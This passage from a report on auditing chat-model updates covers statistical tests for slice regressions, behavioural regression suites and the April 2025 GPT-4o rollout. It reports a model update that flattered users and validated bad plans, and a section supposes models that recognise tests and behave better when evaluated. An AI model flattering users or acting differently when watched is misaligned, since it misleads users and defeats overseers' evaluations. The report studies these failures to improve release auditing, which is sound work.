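Here $s$ is the slice's standard error and $\tau$ is the typical spread of true changes between slices. The noisier the slice, the closer its estimate moves to the average. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses a related method that also draws on the properties that define each group. It reports that this method gives considerably more accurate estimates than analysing each group separately, especially for small groups, including some with fewer than 25 observations.

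That accuracy is an average over groups, and the average misleads when a shift is narrow. Suppose 199 of 200 slices didn't change and one, with 100 graded replies per version, fell from 90% to 50%. The spread $\tau$ is then 2.8 points and the slice's standard error is 5.8 points, so $\lambda$ is 0.19 and the pooled estimate is a fall of about 8 points. The unpooled fall of 40 points is almost seven standard errors and would easily remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction.

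*Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) makes the same point about the uncertainty intervals for pooled estimates. These intervals have their stated reliability across the population of groups but not for each group. Pooled estimates are useful for ranking slices or planning where to collect more data, but an alarm about a slice should depend on that slice's own data.

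### Checking a suspicious slice on fresh data

If software or a person has searched for the worst slice, the fall measured there is probably too large, because the search tends to pick slices where chance added to any real decline. In Kaplan's study, a preliminary run over seven traits found no change in the overall score but clear shifts in two, one of which fell by about 18 points. When Kaplan wrote new questions for both traits, the fall shrank to 12 points, so the shift was real but the first estimate had exaggerated it.

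An auditor can guard against chance findings by fixing each slice's definition and then testing it on prompts that weren't used in the search. The correction for multiple testing then only has to cover the slices being retested. If a search through thousands of slices flags five, confirming a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 1,020 new replies from each model version per slice.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

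An auditor often wants to say how bad each slice could be, and then discuss whichever looks worst. Separate 95% intervals don't allow this, because with 200 of them about 10 will be wrong. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, construct bounds that all hold together. Applied to an update, with both versions scored on the same prompts, the method works as follows:

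1. Calculate the average change in score, $\hat\epsilon(G)$, for every group $G$ on the list.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, putting each item back after drawing it, and recalculate all the averages.
3. Record the largest amount by which any group's new average exceeds its original one, after adjusting for group size.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value $t^*$ that only 5% of these maximums exceed.
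5. Give each group the lower bound $\hat\epsilon(G) - t^* c(G)$, where $c(G)$ is larger for smaller groups.

Step 3 takes the worst error over all groups, so the auditor can look at the results, pick any group, and still rely on its bound. Overlapping groups share many conversations, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. Resampling accounts for this, but the Bonferroni correction doesn't, so it requires more evidence than necessary.

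The guarantee is only approximate in small samples. In simulations by Cherian and Candès, sets of bounds that should have held 90% of the time held 81% to 87% of the time with 100 to 400 data points, and 88% to 91% with 1,600. Very small groups also get wide bounds. The experiments used a setting that widens the bounds further for groups below 1% of the data, so a group with 0.5% of the data gets a margin 2.8 times as wide as its size alone would require.

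When clearing groups, Cherian and Candès limit the risk of wrongly clearing even one, because a false certificate can leave people exposed to harm. When flagging groups, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. They tested this on data from 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. With a false discovery rate of 10%, they flagged nearly every group of under-25s because its rate of wrong "high-risk" labels was more than 5 percentage points above average. Earlier work had reported a disparity between Black and white defendants, and they located it more precisely among younger Black defendants.

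### Decoy calibration

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a more direct way to see what chance can produce. Their procedure, JANUS, compares real slices with fake ones:

1. Fix a list of $L$ yes-or-no properties, such as "the prompt is long", and split the test items into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. On the discovery set, calculate the difference in error rate between items with and without each property.
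3. Create $K$ decoys. For each one, pick a property at random and shuffle its yes and no labels among the items, which keeps the group sizes but breaks any link to the errors.
4. For a given threshold, count the real properties $R$ and the decoys $D$ whose differences are at least that large, and estimate the share of false findings as $\frac{(L/K)\,D}{R}$. Use the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%.
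5. Report a property only if its difference on the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

For example, suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 8 of 200 decoys pass a threshold. We would then expect about $10/200 \times 8 = 0.4$ real properties to pass by chance, so the estimated share of false findings among the 6 that passed is $0.4/6$, or about 7%.

In the main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions that required finding a code in linked tables. It was wrong on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six properties, but five involved the long chains and probably described the same fault. It confirmed none on samples from two public benchmarks.

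Chance findings arose easily in a separate analysis of one of those benchmarks. Of 34 properties, 20 had differences of at least 10 points in the discovery set, but only one of those differences was larger than 95% of the decoy differences. That difference shrank from 36 points to 5 on the holdout set.

Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern found was false, and compared JANUS with Benjamini–Hochberg followed by the same holdout check. JANUS confirmed at least one false pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of the audits, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced the highest rate to about 4%. In other simulations, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and needed a difference of 36 to 47 points to reach 80%.

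Decoys are easy to explain to people without statistical training, but JANUS has no guaranteed false discovery rate, and Benjamini–Hochberg confirmed the same six properties in the main test. There is therefore little reason to prefer decoys where ordinary p-values are available. An auditor who used them on an update would also have to replace the error rate with its change between versions. Even then, the procedure would only find slices that changed more or less than the rest, so it would miss a decline that was equally large in every slice.

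### "No significant difference" and "no worse than a set margin"

An audit with very little data will find no significant fall, and a developer may take this as permission to release. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first sets a margin $m$, the largest fall it would accept, and releases the update only if the data show that the true fall is smaller. Let $\hat D$ be the measured change and $\sigma$ its standard error. The two release rules are

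$$\text{no detected harm: } \hat D + 1.645\,\sigma \ge -m \qquad\qquad \text{non-inferiority: } \hat D - 1.645\,\sigma \ge -m$$

The two rules differ only in the sign before $\sigma$, so more noise makes the left rule easier to pass and the right one harder. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which a slice has truly fallen by 20 points, with a margin of 5 and a standard error of 10. The "no detected harm" rule releases the update 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule releases it 0.08%.

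Another simulation used 32 slices with 512 examples each, where one slice had a true fall of 2.2 points, just beyond the margin of 2. The "no detected harm" rule with a Bonferroni correction released the update in 99.7% of trials, compared with 92.7% when there was only one slice, so correcting for more slices made the harmful update more likely to pass. The non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6% of trials. Harmful updates this close to the margin are the hardest to catch, but a release rule should still not approve nearly all of them.

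A developer that claims an update made no slice materially worse must therefore show non-inferiority in every slice the claim covers. This doesn't require a Bonferroni correction, because a harmful update can pass only if the slice it made materially worse passes, and the risk of that is at most 5% however many other slices there are.

Requiring every slice to pass means that good updates often fail. Suppose an update leaves every slice's average unchanged but changes the result on 9% of prompts, half for better and half for worse. With a margin of 5 points, one slice needs about 220 paired prompts to have an 80% chance of passing. For 200 independent slices to have an 80% chance of all passing, each slice needs about 800 paired prompts, or about 5,000 if the margin is 2 points. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues had candidate models that were more accurate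 on average than the old model, but the test rejected all of them because there were only 35 to 37 examples of each digit.

Published claims rarely meet this standard. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Losses within the margin can also add up. Ten updates that each lose just under 2 points in the same slice could together lose almost 20, so an auditor should also compare each new version with a fixed older one.

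### Whether strict correction sacrifices small groups

A critic could say that a strict correction mainly spares the developer alarms, and that small groups pay for it with undetected harm. The numbers partly support this. The table shows the smallest fall from 90% that an unpaired test would detect with 80% power:

| Replies per version in the slice | No correction | Bonferroni for 200 slices |
|---|---|---|
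| 100 | 15 points | 25 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 2 points |

With the correction, a small slice has to lose about 25 points before an alarm is likely. The small slice is poorly protected even without the correction, because most of the gap between it and the large slice comes from having less data. Dropping the correction would also make real alarms from small groups hard to distinguish from about 10 false ones.

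The developer can instead divide the 5% unequally without changing the overall guarantee. If 10 slices where harm would be severe share half of it and the other 190 share the rest, each of those 10 needs about 1,300 replies per version, instead of 1,760, to detect a fall from 90% to 85%. Each of the others needs about 1,890.

For those severe slices, non-inferiority is safer still. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) contrasts an "optimist", who considers a model fair until the data show otherwise, with a "pessimist", who demands proof that it is fair. A developer may benefit from having little data on a minority under the optimist's rule, whereas under the pessimist's rule missing data makes approval harder, which gives the developer a reason to collect more.

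They also criticise a published rule that multiplies each group's shortfall by its share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, the rule doesn't protect a group with less than 1% of the population, even if the model fails every member. A dashboard that ranks slices by lost satisfaction multiplied by traffic has much the same fault.

Margins can also depend on how much harm a decline could cause. A developer might accept a fall of 5 points in how well the model handles slang but only 1 point in how safely it responds to people who mention suicide. Testing for the smaller margin takes 25 times as much data, other things being equal, and there may never be enough real conversations that mention suicide. If there aren't, the developer has to rely on other evidence, such as simulated users and expert review, or keep the old version for those conversations.

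This reply depends on who sets the margins and how. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make automated decisions, recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action is costly. But it based its own 2-point margin on the size of difference that its 2,000 test items could detect. If a developer did the same for every slice, the groups with the least data would get the widest margins.

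## Behavioural regression suites

Before developers can set a margin for how much worse a model may do on a slice, they must decide what "worse" means for each prompt. They record these decisions in a behavioural regression suite, a fixed set of prompts with stated expectations that they run on the old and new versions of the model.

### When a change counts as a regression

Because regressions are judged by a stated standard, one change can be a regression by one standard and an improvement by another. Suppose an update makes a chat model less agreeable, and the developer's specification asks for honesty and tact:

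| What the user writes | Old reply | New reply | By the user's vote | By the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan to sell phone cases for less than they cost | Praises the plan | Points out that every sale loses money | Worse | Better |
| "My dog died this morning" | Offers sympathy | Lists cremation prices | Worse | Worse |
| "What's the capital of Australia?" | "It's Canberra." | "Canberra." | Same | Same |

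The honest reply about phone cases and the tactless one about the dog would be equally bad if judged by user votes. The specification separates them, but it may be wrong, and a developer could write one that makes every unpopular change look intended. Anyone who claims that an update caused no regressions should therefore state the standard they used, and the developer should write the expectations before anyone reads the new replies.

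A less agreeable model may also start contradicting users who are right. Suppose the suite has 100 prompts in which the user is wrong and 100 in which the user is right. The old version agrees with 60 of the mistaken users and 98 of those who are right, while the new version agrees with 20 and 75. Correct responses rise from 138 to 155 overall, but the new version does worse with users who are right. A suite that tested only mistaken users would miss this decline.

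### Kinds of test item

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for writing such tests that borrows from software engineering. They applied it to programs that classify text as positive, negative or neutral, including a commercial one from Google. CheckList has three types of test, which also work for chat models:

| Type | CheckList example | Google's failure rate | A possible chat test |
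|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: the model must show a required behaviour | "I didn't love the food" is negative | 76.4% | When the booking tool returns an error, the reply must not say that the booking succeeded |
| Invariance: the result should stay the same | Changing the place name in a tweet shouldn't change its sentiment | 20.8% | Adding "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" shouldn't change the answer about Australia's capital |
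| Directional expectation: the result should move in a known direction | Adding "You are lame" shouldn't make a tweet more positive | 34.6% | Adding "I take warfarin" should make advice about ibuprofen more cautious |

Invariance and directional tests compare two replies from the same model, so the developer can write them without knowing the correct answer. But a model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital passes the invariance test, so the suite also needs an item that requires "Canberra".

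Invariance tests suit slices well because the developer can change only the property that defines the slice, such as the user's country, and check that the answer stays the same. They only fit questions whose answers shouldn't depend on that property. Advice on how to get melatonin, for example, should change with the country.

CheckList can produce many prompts from one template, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". With 10 negations, 10 verbs and 20 things, this template gives 2,000 sentences. They would reveal a model that handles "didn't" correctly but not "can't say I". Because the sentences are so similar, they provide much less information than 2,000 unrelated ones.

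Having a system for writing tests seems to help. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's input changes, such as typos and synonyms, for large language models.

### Graders, repeated runs and thresholds

A short program can grade an item that requires a particular phone number or forbids a particular phrase. Most advice has to be graded by a person or an LLM judge. The judge's own tastes affect the grade less when the question is narrow, such as "Does this reply say that the booking succeeded?", than when it is "Which reply is better?" The same judge must grade both versions of the chat model. If an LLM judge's maker updates it between the two runs and it becomes stricter, the chat model graded second can appear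 worse than it is.

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so some answers will flip between right and wrong from one run to the next even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 items correctly 90% of the time, both before and after an update. A single run of each version will show about 90 items going from right to wrong and another 90 from wrong to right.

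Running each item five times and taking the majority result reduces both figures to about eight. But an item that falls from ten successes in ten runs to six still passes by majority, so comparing success rates is better.

The share of runs a model must pass on each item should depend on how much harm a failure would do. A majority rule might do for the tone of a joke, but it would also pass a model that lies about bookings 40% of the time. Rare failures take many runs to detect. If a model fails an item 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten runs will show no failure, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

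### Negative flips

A negative flip is a test item that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. If $n_-$ of $N$ items flip this way and $n_+$ go from wrong to right, accuracy changes by

$$\frac{n_+ - n_-}{N}$$

Suppose the old version gets 850 of 1,000 items right. The new version fixes 60 items and breaks 40, so accuracy rises from 85% to 87%. One slice has 100 of the items:

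| | Items | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slice | 100 | 2 | 30 | −28 points |
| Everything else | 900 | 58 | 10 | +5.3 points |
| Whole suite | 1,000 | 60 | 40 | +2 points |

The evidence of harm in the slice is much stronger than the evidence of overall improvement. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as the overall 60 to 40 would occur about 6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the slice's 30 to 2 about once in four million times. The harm would remain significant even after a strict correction for testing many slices.

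Flips can also reveal damage that doesn't show in a slice's accuracy. A slice with 15 gains and 15 losses has the same accuracy as before, but if all 15 losses concern refunds, the developer has found a smaller slice to investigate.

### The 2023 study of changes in ChatGPT

In 2023, many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June.

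Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always said "prime" would have scored 100%. They tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence that it had lost capability.

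A later version of the study added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy on the enlarged set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. If the March version still scored 97.6% on primes, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites, which seems to contradict the objection. The results probably differ because the two teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 19 in 20 of those have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded such numbers to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version could apparently recognise even numbers but seldom recognised products of two large primes.

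The June version also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four. Without that instruction, even the March version scored only 59.6% on the mixed set.

In the programming task, the result depended on the grading method. Between the earlier version of GPT-4 and the June version, the share of replies that ran as code without editing fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around the code. With the extra text removed, the share of correct solutions rose from 52% to 70% between the same versions. The update therefore helped people who copied code from a chat window but broke software that ran the replies directly. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that changed behaviour can hurt users as much as lost capability. A suite should therefore grade format and content separately.

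Other changes were regressions only by some standards. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of opinion-survey questions in March and 22.1% in June, which might be an improvement under a specification that requires neutrality.

A small change in accuracy can hide many flips. On the medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed, so up to 14% of the questions could have been negative flips. Some of those changes were probably noise. On the opinion survey, two runs of the March version of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8% of questions and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%, compared with 27% between the two versions. Any suite can easily check for this noise by running the old version twice.

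OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it changed the models, so the study can't show whether user votes played any part.

### Ranking the slices most likely to have regressed

Running a full suite can be expensive, especially when each item is a long task for a coding agent. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, try to find the damaged slices by running only a few items from each. Their method works as follows:

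1. Run the old version on the whole suite and keep its logs.
2. Calculate ten numbers from each log, such as the share of steps the agent spent on testing.
3. Group items with similar numbers and the same outcome, so that the old version solved nearly all the items in a slice or nearly none.
4. Run the new version on one to four items per slice.
5. Use a classifier trained on other updates to predict whether each slice got worse, got better or stayed the same.
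6. Rank the predicted regressions first, then the improvements, then the unchanged slices. Within each group, put the slices whose logs point to the largest change at the top.

The suite was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from open-source Python projects. The team tested two changes of model and two of the agent's instructions:

| Change | Issues solved | Slices that got worse | Share of those the classifier found | Gain over random order |
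|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% to 63.4% | 13 of 52 | 80% | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% to 76.8% | 7 of 52 | 66% | 46% |
| First change of instructions | 56.4% to 50.6% | 28 of 52 | 88% | 43% |
| Second change of instructions | 37.8% to 62.4% | 12 of 60 | 75% | 44% |

The last column, for four items per slice, compares how quickly the ranking and a random order find the regressed slices, averaged over all possible numbers of slices inspected. With one item per slice, the gain over random order was 8% to 34%.

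Random order is a weak baseline. The median slice had only five to eight items, so running four of them comes close to testing the whole slice. Ranking slices by the drop on those four items would use the same runs and be a fairer comparison. Muse and colleagues also report the best of 12 variants of the method for each change, which probably makes the gains look larger than a developer would get.

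Three of the changes raised the average while several slices got worse, but the way the team built the slices may exaggerate the declines. Suppose an agent solves each of 100 issues half the time, and an update changes nothing. The old version happens to solve 50, and the developer puts those into one slice. The new version will solve only about 25 of them, so the slice's score appears to fall from 100% to about 50%. Muse and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero to reduce such effects, but agents' results can still vary between runs. Running the old version a second time would show how many slices get worse by chance.

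The experiments covered only coding agents. A version for chat models would need other signals, perhaps reply length or refusal rate, and these might not predict regressions equally well.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, proposes a way to certify that an update is no worse than the old version by more than a chosen tolerance. It applies when the score depends only on the model's answer and the correct label, as in sorting messages into categories. Matching answers then always get the same score, even if both are wrong. Let $A$ be 1 if the versions disagree on a prompt and 0 if they agree, and let $D$ be the new version's error minus the old version's. The increase in the error rate is then

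$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[D\,A], \qquad |\Delta| \le \rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of prompts on which the versions disagree. A developer can measure $\rho$ without any labels by running both versions on the same traffic. If it is clearly below the tolerance, the update passes, since even a loss on every disagreement would be acceptable.

Otherwise the developer labels a random sample of the disagreements. Suppose the versions disagree on 600 of 20,000 prompts, and people label 200 of those. The old version alone is right on 95, the new one alone on 75, and neither on 30. The new version is therefore right on 20 fewer prompts in the sample, or about 60 fewer across all 600. Its error rate on the full 20,000 is about 0.3 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 0.2 points. Labelling 200 prompts chosen at random from all 20,000 would include only about six disagreements and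 give a standard error of about 1.1 points.

Balachandran's protocol, DISCERN, uses a confidence interval that remains valid however often the developer checks the results. DISCERN passes the update when the whole interval is below the tolerance and raises an alarm when the whole interval is above zero.

The main tests used 715 pairs of image and text classifiers, with a tolerance of one percentage point. Of 1,672 audits of acceptable updates, 56% needed no labels. The 163 with disagreement rates above 1% needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when labelling everything. DISCERN caught 651 of 660 cases in which the error rate had risen by at least two points, and raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities. It also worked on 70 pairs of small language models trained to classify reviews or news.

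The disagreement rate is only an upper limit on the harm an update can do. An update that changes 10% of answers might fix nine in every hundred and break one, or fix one and break nine. In Balachandran's experiments, retraining on slightly noisy inputs changed up to 5% of answers without making the model less accurate. Retraining with 30% of the labels corrupted typically changed only 1.5% of answers but raised the error rate by 0.8 points.

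A low overall disagreement rate also doesn't rule out damage to individual slices. If the two versions disagree on 0.5% of traffic, the update passes a test with a tolerance of one percentage point. But those disagreements could all come from one slice, making up 0.5% of traffic, where every answer went from right to wrong. DISCERN can test each slice separately, with a Bonferroni correction. In 72 audits with eight slices each, this flagged 89% of the damaged slices and three undamaged ones.

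The guarantee doesn't cover open-ended chat replies graded by a judge, and almost every chat prompt would count as a disagreement. A developer could still reduce each reply to a decision, such as whether it confirms a booking, and compare those decisions, if software can extract them reliably. Balachandran tested no models trained on human preferences.

Developers also must not use user votes to choose which disagreements to label. If they label a disagreement because a user complained about the reply, the sample will contain too many bad replies and the guarantee will no longer hold.

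### What suites miss

A suite only finds faults that someone thought to test for. OpenAI, for example, had no deployment test for sycophancy in April 2025. Ribeiro and colleagues describe CheckList's list of language skills as a starting point that users should extend. Developers can add a test after every incident, but it only helps if the same fault recurs.

Prompts from real traffic cover situations that no test writer would invent. OpenAI uses them on a large scale by taking recent conversations and having a candidate model generate new replies. But these prompts don't come with a specified expected behaviour, so someone still has to decide what to count, or compare the two versions' replies and look for surprises. The recorded user was also reacting to the old version, so regenerating one reply can't show how the conversation would have gone with the new version from the start.

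Comparing two versions can't reveal a fault they share. If both falsely confirm 30% of failed bookings, there are few negative flips and the measured change is zero. The suite therefore needs absolute limits too, such as no more than 1% false confirmations. This matters even more if the developer would restore the old version in an emergency.

Suites also lose value with use, most obviously when developers train on the test items. Choosing between candidates has a similar effect. Suppose 20 candidates would all get 90% of prompts right in the long run, and the developer picks the one with the best score on a 400-item suite. If their scores vary independently, the chosen candidate will score about 93% on average, even though it is no better than the others. Balachandran also warns that repeated use exhausts a fixed suite.

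In a talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed contamination, where test material ends up in the training data, among the hard problems in evaluating language models. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid it by using the 50 newest easy problems from a programming site. A developer can similarly keep some test items away from everyone who trains the model and regularly write new ones. If the model does much better on the old items than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty, the old items have probably stopped measuring the behaviour.

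Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better than it does with users. Suppose the old version fails on 10% of real prompts and the new version on 20%, but neither fails when it recognises a test. If the old version recognises 20% of the tests and the new one 80%, their measured failure rates are 8% and 4%, so the measured rate halves even though the rate on real prompts has doubled.

A model is less likely to recognise a test built from real prompts. A developer can also check for recognition directly by writing each item in two forms, one that looks like an exam question and one that looks like an ordinary message with typos and irrelevant details. If the model does better on the exam form, the result for the ordinary form is the safer guide to what users will get.

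## Expert review, and what to do when it contradicts the metrics

Someone who chats with a new version for an hour can notice a fault that nobody wrote a test for. Expert review relies on this open-ended testing, but it produces a judgement instead of a score, and a judgement can be hard to defend when it contradicts the metrics. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update with good test results even though some of the company's reviewers had doubts about it.

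### How developers run an expert review

Two other kinds of human testing are easy to confuse with expert review:

| | The person's task | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Use the model normally and judge whether it behaves as intended | A written judgement, possibly about something nobody asked |
| Red teaming | Try to make the model fail, as an attacker would | Conversations in which it failed |
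| Paid rating | Score given replies on a given scale | Numbers |

A red teamer trying to extract instructions for a weapon may ignore the model's tendency to praise bad business plans. A paid rater may notice the praise but have nowhere to record it on a form about accuracy and grammar. In 2025, OpenAI had internal experts test every new model, but it used red teaming only for frontier models and risky new product features. An ordinary update could therefore reach users without red teaming.

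The simplest method is free conversation, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Experienced model designers talk to the candidate and judge, partly by taste, whether it is helpful and respectful and fits the Model Spec. This can reveal surprises, but it covers small slices badly. Suppose 14 reviewers hold 50 conversations each, 1% of those are in Croatian, and the candidate fails in a fifth of Croatian conversations. The team has only seven Croatian conversations and a 15% chance of seeing the failure three times or more. A Croatian speaker who holds all 50 conversations in Croatian has a 99.9% chance. Developers should therefore assign native speakers to languages and specialists to topics such as medicine.

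In a blind side-by-side comparison, reviewers see both versions' replies in random order and choose between them without knowing which version is new. This can quickly test a hunch. If one reviewer suspects that the new version flatters people, a colleague can pick the more flattering of two replies to each of 20 prompts. If the versions flatter equally, the colleague has only a 0.6% chance of picking the new one 16 times or more. Blinding fails if an obvious habit, such as using more emoji, reveals which version is new.

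Reviewers should write down what they found in a form that others can check. "The new version praised 9 of 12 bad business plans and the old one praised 3" is much easier to act on than "the model feels off", especially with the conversations attached and a note of which rule in the specification the praise breaks. The developer can also add those 12 prompts to the regression suite.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

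OpenAI published accounts of this update on 29 April and 2 May 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously.

OpenAI says the update, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a new reward signal, did well in offline evaluations and the A/B test, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. No deployment test measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company gave more weight to the users in the A/B test than to the expert testers, and later described this as "the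 wrong call".

Unnamed employees gave the Times a more critical account. Engineers had built many candidates and A/B tested a handful of them. Four employees said users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

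These accounts differ on how specific the warning was. If reviewers were discussing HH's sycophancy by name before the launch, "slightly off" is a considerable understatement. Both accounts could be true if the decision-makers never heard about the discussion, or heard a milder version of it. A written finding would have made either less likely.

After the release on 24 and 25 April, users complained about ChatGPT's absurd flattery. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. By 28 April, OpenAI had changed the system prompt and begun restoring an earlier version.

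The system prompt may also have been part of the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects on behaviour. Reviewers therefore need to test the model with the exact system prompt that users will get.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, an update from late March that was itself sycophantic. They report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, names a version from November 2024 instead. The Times account seems more likely, because it fits a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.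 If the Times account is right, a side-by-side comparison of HH and GG would have revealed only the flattery that HH added.

### The argument for releasing it

OpenAI's reasons for the release amount to an argument with three premises:

1. Users in the A/B test preferred the new version.
2. If users prefer a version, it is better for them.
3. Vague doubts from a few experts do not outweigh that evidence.

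Users probably did prefer HH in the test, but OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may enjoy praise at first and tire of it within days. OpenAI also picked HH as the best-liked of several candidates, and this kind of selection favours flattery in much the same way as training on votes does. If the candidates are equally useful and users enjoy flattery, the most flattering one will be chosen.

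Treating users' preference as evidence of benefit is reasonable when they can check the result, as with a spreadsheet formula that either works or doesn't. It is much less reasonable when the harm comes later or the user enjoys the harmful reply. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study in which OpenAI and MIT recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may simply use chatbots more, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, but it does show that a high return rate is poor evidence of benefit.

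A developer can't tell from the depth of people's attachment to a model which users the model is helping. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that over 20,000 people signed petitions when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. One user said the model had talked him out of suicide. A victims' support group had meanwhile collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o.

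**Vague doubts don't outweigh the test result.** Their weight depends on how often reviewers have doubts about harmless updates. Suppose 10% of updates are harmfully sycophantic. Because users like flattery, 90% of those updates win their A/B tests, compared with 70% of the others. Reviewers feel uneasy about 60% of the sycophantic updates and 15% of the others, whatever the A/B result. All these figures are invented. The odds that an update is sycophantic, given both a win and uneasy reviewers, are then

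$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.7} \times \frac{0.6}{0.15} = \frac{4}{7}$$

which is a probability of 36%. The A/B win on its own raises the probability from 10% to 12.5%, because a sycophantic update is more likely to win. The reviewers' unease then almost triples it. At 36%, the developer should wait if releasing a sycophantic update would be more than 1.75 times as bad as delaying a good one.

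So the third premise is wrong under these assumptions, even though the reviewers can't say what bothers them. The premise would be right if they felt uneasy about nearly every update. A developer can find out which case applies by recording the reviewers' judgements before each launch and checking later which ones were justified.

### Would slicing have caught the fault?

Breaking down the A/B results by topic would probably not have helped. In this invented example, the thumbs-up rate rises by half a point for each extra point of useful replies and by a fifth of a point for each extra point of flattering ones:

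| Topic | Change in useful replies | Change in flattering replies | Change in thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | +2 points | +5 points | +2 points |
| Travel | 0 | +10 points | +2 points |
| Personal advice | −6 points | +40 points | +5 points |

The thumbs-up rate rises for every topic, and it rises most for the topic where the replies became less useful. Smaller slices wouldn't fix this, because the thumbs-up rate in each slice would still combine usefulness with flattery.

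Even a small sycophancy test would have been more useful, such as asking both versions about 100 bad plans and counting how many each praised. The April fault was so widespread that the overall count would probably have revealed it. To find a narrower fault, the developer would need to break down the count by slice.

The breakdown of votes could still have been useful by prompting people to read conversations. Someone who wondered why approval had jumped for personal advice might have found the reason by reading 20 of those chats, which would have been a form of expert review.

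### Should reviewers have a veto?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued after the rollback that the internal experts should have a veto. If they collectively say that something is wrong, anyone who wants to launch must first convince them. At a minimum, the developer must find out what is bothering them before launching.

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch and to block launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. But the promise doesn't specify who decides or how many reviewers must have doubts to block a launch. Managers could consider the reviewers' objections, overrule them again, and still have followed the procedure.

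Commercial pressure has continued. According to four employees who spoke to the Times, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 and wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

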